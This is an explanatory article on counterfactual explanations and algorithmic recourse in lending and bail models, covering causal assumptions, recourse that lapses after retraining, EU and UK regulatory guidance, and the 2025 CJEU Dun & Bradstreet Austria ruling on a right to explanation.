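In the German credit data, a 32-year-old man asked for $1,938 over 24 months and the model classed him as a bad risk. If his features were treated as independent, the best advice was to wait until he was 38. Using the causal model, he could instead apply a year later for $800 less, which took 42% less effort. Across 50 such people, the advice that treated features as independent required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. But Karimi and colleagues assumed the causal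 diagram, estimated the strength of its links from the data, and then used it to judge both kinds of advice, so the figures measure the extra effort caused by ignoring causal links only if the diagram is right.

A lender may not be able to get the right causal diagram. Much as Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017, Karimi and colleagues concede that the true causal model is rarely known. They still recommend counterfactuals for checking data.

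Treating features as independent is itself a causal model, and usually a false one. A lender that gives advice without building a causal model relies on this one by default. A later paper, *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), takes a probabilistic approach for cases where the lender only partly knows the causal links.

### Features are not actions

Even with a correct causal model of the features, an applicant may not know what to do. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) pointed out that nobody simply "increases income". People change jobs, ask for a raise or work longer hours, and each of these affects the rest of their record differently.

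Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding their income in thousands to five points for each year in their current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has been in their job for three years scores 55, and learns that an income of 45,000 would have been enough. They find a new job that pays 47,000. Their years in the job drop to zero, their score drops to 47, and the lender refuses them again. If they had stayed in the old job for another year without a raise, they would have scored 60. The explanation was true, but it left out time in the job, which the applicant needed to keep unchanged for the higher income to be enough.

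Barocas and colleagues identified other hidden assumptions. Scaling features by how much they vary in the data doesn't measure how much effort it takes to change them, and two lenders with different data could give the same person different advice. The advice also doesn't account for the rest of a person's life, such as a planned move to a job with better health insurance. It also rests on the assumption that getting closer to the target always helps. A model might give higher scores to people with two to four years in their job and lower scores after five, so an applicant who overshoots could end up worse off.

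The lender has to make all these choices. It could pick the explanation that leads to the interest rate most profitable for itself. To tailor advice to the applicant's interests, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, which would seriously intrude on their privacy. It could offer many options and let the applicant choose, but enough options would let outsiders reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues proposed that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers consider a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest.

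They also noticed that advice on what is easiest to change can hide what mattered most. This is a drawback of moving from explanation to recourse. A counterfactual that requires a Black law student to be white, as two did in the 2017 paper, gives the student nothing to act on but is valuable as grounds for a complaint. A recourse method would hold race fixed, so its result would be either a higher exam score to aim for or a finding that the student has no recourse. The 2017 paper aimed to help people both contest a decision and alter the next one, and these aims can call for different explanations.

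### When the model changes

A lender may retrain its model before an applicant has finished acting on the advice. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how often the advice still works after retraining. They trained a model, generated recourse for everyone it refused, and trained a second model of the same type on newer or corrected data. They then counted how many of those people the second model would still refuse if they made the recommended changes.

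The table gives the share that lapsed. The bail data come from 1978 and 1980, and the credit data are the German dataset before and after a correction. "Actionable recourse" is the method of Ustun and colleagues. "Causal" is a method by Karimi and colleagues, which Rawal and colleagues could run only on the credit data.

| Model | Bail: 2017 search | Bail: actionable recourse | Credit: 2017 search | Credit: actionable recourse | Credit: causal |
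|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98.3% | 96.6% | 3.9% | 7.8% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0.7% | 0.05% | 36.8% | 35% | 96.1% |
| Boosted trees | 0.5% | 0% | 23.7% | 8% | 12.5% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 3.1% | 0% | 100% | not reported |
| Small neural network | 91.4% | 19.3% | no recourse found | no recourse found | no recourse found |
| Large neural network | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | no recourse found |

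I see no pattern here that a lender could rely on. Recourse from random forests looked safe on the bail data, but a third or more of it failed on the credit data. Accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether recourse will last either. Both logistic regressions on the bail data were at least 94% accurate, yet nearly all the advice from the first failed under the second. A third test, with school data from Jordan and then Kuwait, had failure rates of 30% or more, but it involved about 250 pupils and a change of country, which makes it very different from routine retraining.

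Rawal and colleagues also explain why advice to make the smallest sufficient change is fragile. Such a change takes the applicant just over the decision boundary, so a small shift in the boundary undoes it. For a linear model whose boundary moves by $\delta$ against the applicant, they derive that a fraction $1 - e^{-\rho\delta}$ of the advice lapses, where $1/\rho$ is the average margin by which the recommended changes clear the boundary. If the boundary moves by that average margin, 63% of the advice lapses.

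The salary example shows the same trade-off. If the lender raises its threshold from $225,000 to $230,000, the applicant who followed the causal advice is refused, but the one who waited for a $100,000 salary still gets the loan.

A promise to honour a counterfactual for a set period, as Wachter and colleagues proposed, would protect the applicant completely, but the lender would have to approve people its new model considers bad risks. Researchers have mostly looked instead for recourse that stays valid when the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced one such method, ROAR. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes the general approach, which is to consider a range of models that might replace the current one and choose the action that does best under the worst of them. It also cites evidence that recourse can become invalid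 when developers retrain a model from different random starting weights. Rawal and colleagues' argument implies that a larger safety margin will usually require more effort from the applicant.

### What is still open

Some of these problems are now much smaller because methods exist that handle mixed data, hold features fixed, prove that a person has no recourse, or allow for retraining. The harder problems concern the person rather than the model, and researchers are still working on them. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) addresses the gap between features and actions by defining a counterfactual explanation as an alternative course of action. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) studies people whose prediction cannot change, and *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) deals with the fact that one applicant can change what another cannot.

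Russell, Ustun, Karimi, Rawal and their co-authors all tested on stored datasets rather than real applicants, so "acting on advice" meant editing a row and running the model again. The 2026 paper cites research on how people experience customised recourse and react to actionable explanations, but people can like advice that then fails. Barocas and colleagues suggested starting from records of how earlier applicants got from refusal to approval. Lenders already hold such records for anyone who was refused and applied again.

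## Use in regulatory guidance and the courts

In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed that data controllers voluntarily offer counterfactual explanations. The University of Oxford wrote in its research-assessment statement that EU guidelines cite the work on counterfactuals "as good examples of explainable AI", and that the work "heavily influenced" UK guidance. The guidance texts support the claim about the UK better than the claim about the EU.

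### The EU guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body made up of data protection authorities, adopted the first version of its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* on 3 October 2017. The guidelines' reading list dates the counterfactual paper to 6 October, so the paper could have influenced only the revised version of February 2018.

In that version, the word "counterfactual" appears only once, in the paper's title, which is one of 30 items in an annex headed "Further reading". The annex also lists a *New York Times* article and a UNICEF discussion paper on children's privacy. The guidelines "take account of" everything on the list, according to a line above it, but their main text doesn't recommend or describe counterfactual explanations.

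The Working Party advised controllers to find simple ways to tell people the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it. In one of its examples, a lender that rejects someone over a credit score lists the main characteristics it considered, such as payment arrears and insolvency records, with their source and relevance. The lender does not say how different any of these would have had to be for the application to succeed. Another example, closer to a counterfactual, is a motor insurer's app that compares fictional drivers and gives tips on changing dangerous habits to lower the premium. The Working Party thought similar visual techniques could explain past decisions.

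On the law, the Working Party was closer to the paper in which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi denied that the GDPR creates a right to explanation. It read Article 15(1)(h), one of the GDPR's provisions on "meaningful information", as covering the consequences of the processing, "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". It also warned controllers not to avoid Article 22 by adding a token human to the process. Oxford credits Wachter's earlier paper with prompting that warning. This is plausible, since the paper is on the same reading list, but the Working Party named no source for the warning. The guidelines show only that the Working Party cited the counterfactual paper.

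### The UK guidance

UK regulators adopted the idea of counterfactual explanations. In 2018 the government asked the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the country's data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, its national institute for data science and AI, to write advice on explaining AI decisions. They published *Explaining decisions made with AI* in May 2020, according to SCL's news report of the same title (2020). The advice sets out good practice and is not a statutory code, as ICO and The Alan Turing Institute's *Part 2* explains.

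The ICO includes counterfactual explanation in *Annexe 3*, a table of 11 techniques mostly for explaining black boxes. It describes the technique as giving information about how a person could get a better result if specific factors changed. It also suggests considering counterfactuals while developing a lending model, so that the model includes inputs applicants can change. This goes further than the 2017 proposal, which took the trained model as given. In the *Task 3* checklist, the ICO asks technical teams to confirm that they have included counterfactual tools and "actionable recourse for individual cases". *Annexe 4* lists the 2017 paper and the recourse paper by Ustun and colleagues as further reading on counterfactuals.

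The entry also covers the technique's limits. So many features might change a result that an organisation's choice of which to mention can seem arbitrary. A counterfactual is also less able to expose harmful interactions between features because it leaves the model closed. The ICO and the Turing therefore recommend combining it with other techniques. They also tell organisations that use social or demographic data to prefer a model people can interpret directly. Wachter and colleagues had presented counterfactuals as a way to avoid opening the black box, whereas the UK guidance treats them as one of several tools for organisations that have already justified using a black-box model.

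Oxford's phrase "heavily influenced" fits the guidance's entry on counterfactuals but somewhat overstates the influence on the guidance as a whole. The entry uses the idea but not the 2017 formula. Russell and Wachter also had close ties to the Turing, where Russell worked in 2017 and Wachter began the paper on the right to explanation.

The law behind the guidance changed on 5 February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The ICO put the 2020 guidance under review, though it was still online in July 2026. The ICO also consulted on new draft guidance about automated decisions (ICO, 2026). According to Inside Privacy's *UK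 ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, the consultation ran until 29 May, and the draft warns organisations against "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms".

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The most important legal text on the subject came from a dispute in Austria. A mobile operator refused a woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract that would have cost €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved.

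The company argued that trade secrets meant it did not have to tell her more. It had sent her a score and stated that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. This information suggested that her credit standing was very good. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had infringed the GDPR. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had supplied nothing further.

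CK challenged this before Vienna's Administrative Court, which had to decide exactly what information the company owed her. The court's expert said that she needed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to be able to check the information against other people's results, which meant at least 25 comparable cases, according to Richard de la Tour (2024) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. He was the case's Advocate General, a member of the EU's Court of Justice who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide.

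The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. The judges first waited for their ruling in another case, SCHUFA, which held in December 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. This mattered to CK because the phone operator had refused her, but Dun & Bradstreet had produced the score.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of both how an automated decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced for them (paragraph 57). The judges compared how the GDPR's language versions express "meaningful" information. The Dutch and Portuguese texts refer to useful information and the Spanish and Polish texts to important information, while the English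 and German words also suggest that people must be able to understand it. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another. They also considered the purpose of the information, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, and reasoned that nobody can do this properly without understanding the reasons for the decision.

Under paragraph 59, a company cannot satisfy this right merely by providing a complex formula or describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference between the rating it reported to CK and the one that lost her the contract.

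According to paragraph 62, the Vienna court could apply this to profiling like CK's by finding it sufficient for the company to tell her how far a variation in her data "would have led to a different result".

The Court of Justice also held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

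### The authors' remedy without their premise

Paragraph 62 allows something close to what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed, but the Court of Justice based it on a binding right to an explanation, which they had said did not exist. The Court used the non-binding Recital 71 to interpret Article 15, which is binding. Its conclusion also contradicts the Working Party's reading of that article, although the Court cited other passages of the Working Party's guidelines with approval.

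Nothing in the judgment connects paragraph 62 with the counterfactual paper. The paragraph names no author and does not use the word "counterfactual". This is weak evidence either way, because the Court does not normally cite academic work. Advocates General do, but Richard de la Tour did not cite the counterfactual paper. He cited Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi's paper denying a right to explanation, in a footnote with work by Goodman and Flaxman and by Selbst and Powles. He relied on Selbst and Powles for his view that information is meaningful if it enables people to use their rights.

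He did not recommend counterfactuals either. He wanted people to learn the method, the criteria and how the company weighted them, and suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases could help. The judges may have taken the idea in paragraph 62 from the literature or the parties' arguments, or they may have thought of it themselves, since someone who has just been refused is likely to ask what would have made the difference.

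The paragraph is also looser than the 2017 definition. It describes one thing that a national court "could" accept, and it does not ask for the smallest change. The company must still make clear which data it used. The invented lender in the first section counts both income and debt. If it tells an applicant only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, the counterfactual is true, but the applicant does not learn that debt counted. A cautious lender would name both features, explain how they affect the score, and then add the counterfactual.

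### Newer rights to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. The newer AI Act reaches further. Its Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, where the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so it will probably matter most for decisions in which a human takes part. As passed in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk systems.

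The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. According to the blog article *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the directive entitles consumers to an explanation whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of their data. Neither law mentions counterfactuals, so companies and courts have to decide whether a counterfactual is enough of an explanation.

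The Commission's proposals of November 2025 would also amend Article 22 of the GDPR. A company could then use an automated decision to enter into a contract even if a human could have made the decision. This would probably lead to more automated decisions, and so to more people who can demand an explanation under the 2025 judgment.

### Does a counterfactual do what the law wants?

Counterfactuals suit the judgment because they are short and can be read without technical expertise. One or two of them also reveal little about how a company weighs its data, so the company has less reason to invoke trade secrets.

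A counterfactual might have helped CK. The Vienna court's expert gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data used. If CK had learned that a different address would have got her the contract, she could have checked whether the company had her correct address, and objected to a judgment based on where she lives.

But the company chooses which counterfactual to give. The invented lender's threshold is 25, so it could truthfully offer its applicant any of these:

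| Income | Debt | Income minus twice the debt |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10 | 25 |
| 40 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 35 | 5 | 25 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 25 |

With only two features, the choice of counterfactual is fairly harmless. But a company whose model penalises women or certain districts could choose one that mentions only income. This would be true but would hide the applicant's best ground for a complaint. The company's duty to make clear which data it used helps a little, because the applicant would at least learn that the data included sex or address. A court could go further and require the company to state, for each feature, whether changing it alone would have changed the result and, if so, to what value.

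A developer can also build a model that misleads the search. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues trained neural networks so that counterfactual searches found similarly large changes for two groups of people, which would reassure an auditor. When they altered the data of people in the favoured group in a particular small way, the same searches found much smaller changes, up to 20 times smaller for some groups. They tested four search methods, including the 2017 one, on loan data and on data about violent crime.

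The attack depends on searches that can get stuck before they reach the nearest counterfactual. If a search always found the nearest one, a small shift in someone's data could shorten the distance by no more than the size of the shift. A person who is 2 units from approval and moves by 0.1 is still at least 1.9 units away. Solver-based methods such as MACE, which determine the nearest distance almost exactly, should therefore resist this attack, and an auditor could require a company to use one. These methods would not stop a company from picking the most convenient of several true explanations.

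Even an honest counterfactual is useful only if people understand it. Warren, Keane and Byrne tested this with 127 volunteers in *Features of Explainability* (2022). The volunteers saw explanations of decisions by a simple system that judged whether people were over the alcohol limit for driving, and then had to predict its decisions. Those who saw counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those who saw no explanation, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations, which simply state the reason for a decision. Yet they found the counterfactuals more satisfying than the causal explanations and trusted them more. That should worry anyone who wants explanations to help people contest decisions, because extra trust without extra understanding may make people less likely to object. (The volunteers had no decision of their own to contest, so the experiment did not measure this.)

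Some researchers doubt that technical explanations of any kind serve the law's purpose. SmarterArticles describes three papers from 2026 that make this case. A systematic review by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. Łukasz Górski called technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Three researchers in Germany argued that, for mathematical reasons, the most popular explanation methods cannot show whether a decision was wrong.

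The German researchers' objection is partly right about counterfactuals. A counterfactual describes what the model does, so it can be accurate even when the model is bad. Suppose a credit model wrongly treats CK's district as a sign that people won't pay their bills. The company could correctly tell her that she would have got the contract with an address elsewhere. She would then know what to object to, which she could not learn from a list of inputs. But to show that the model is wrong about her district, she would also need to know how reliably people there pay, and the company is far more likely than she is to have that information.
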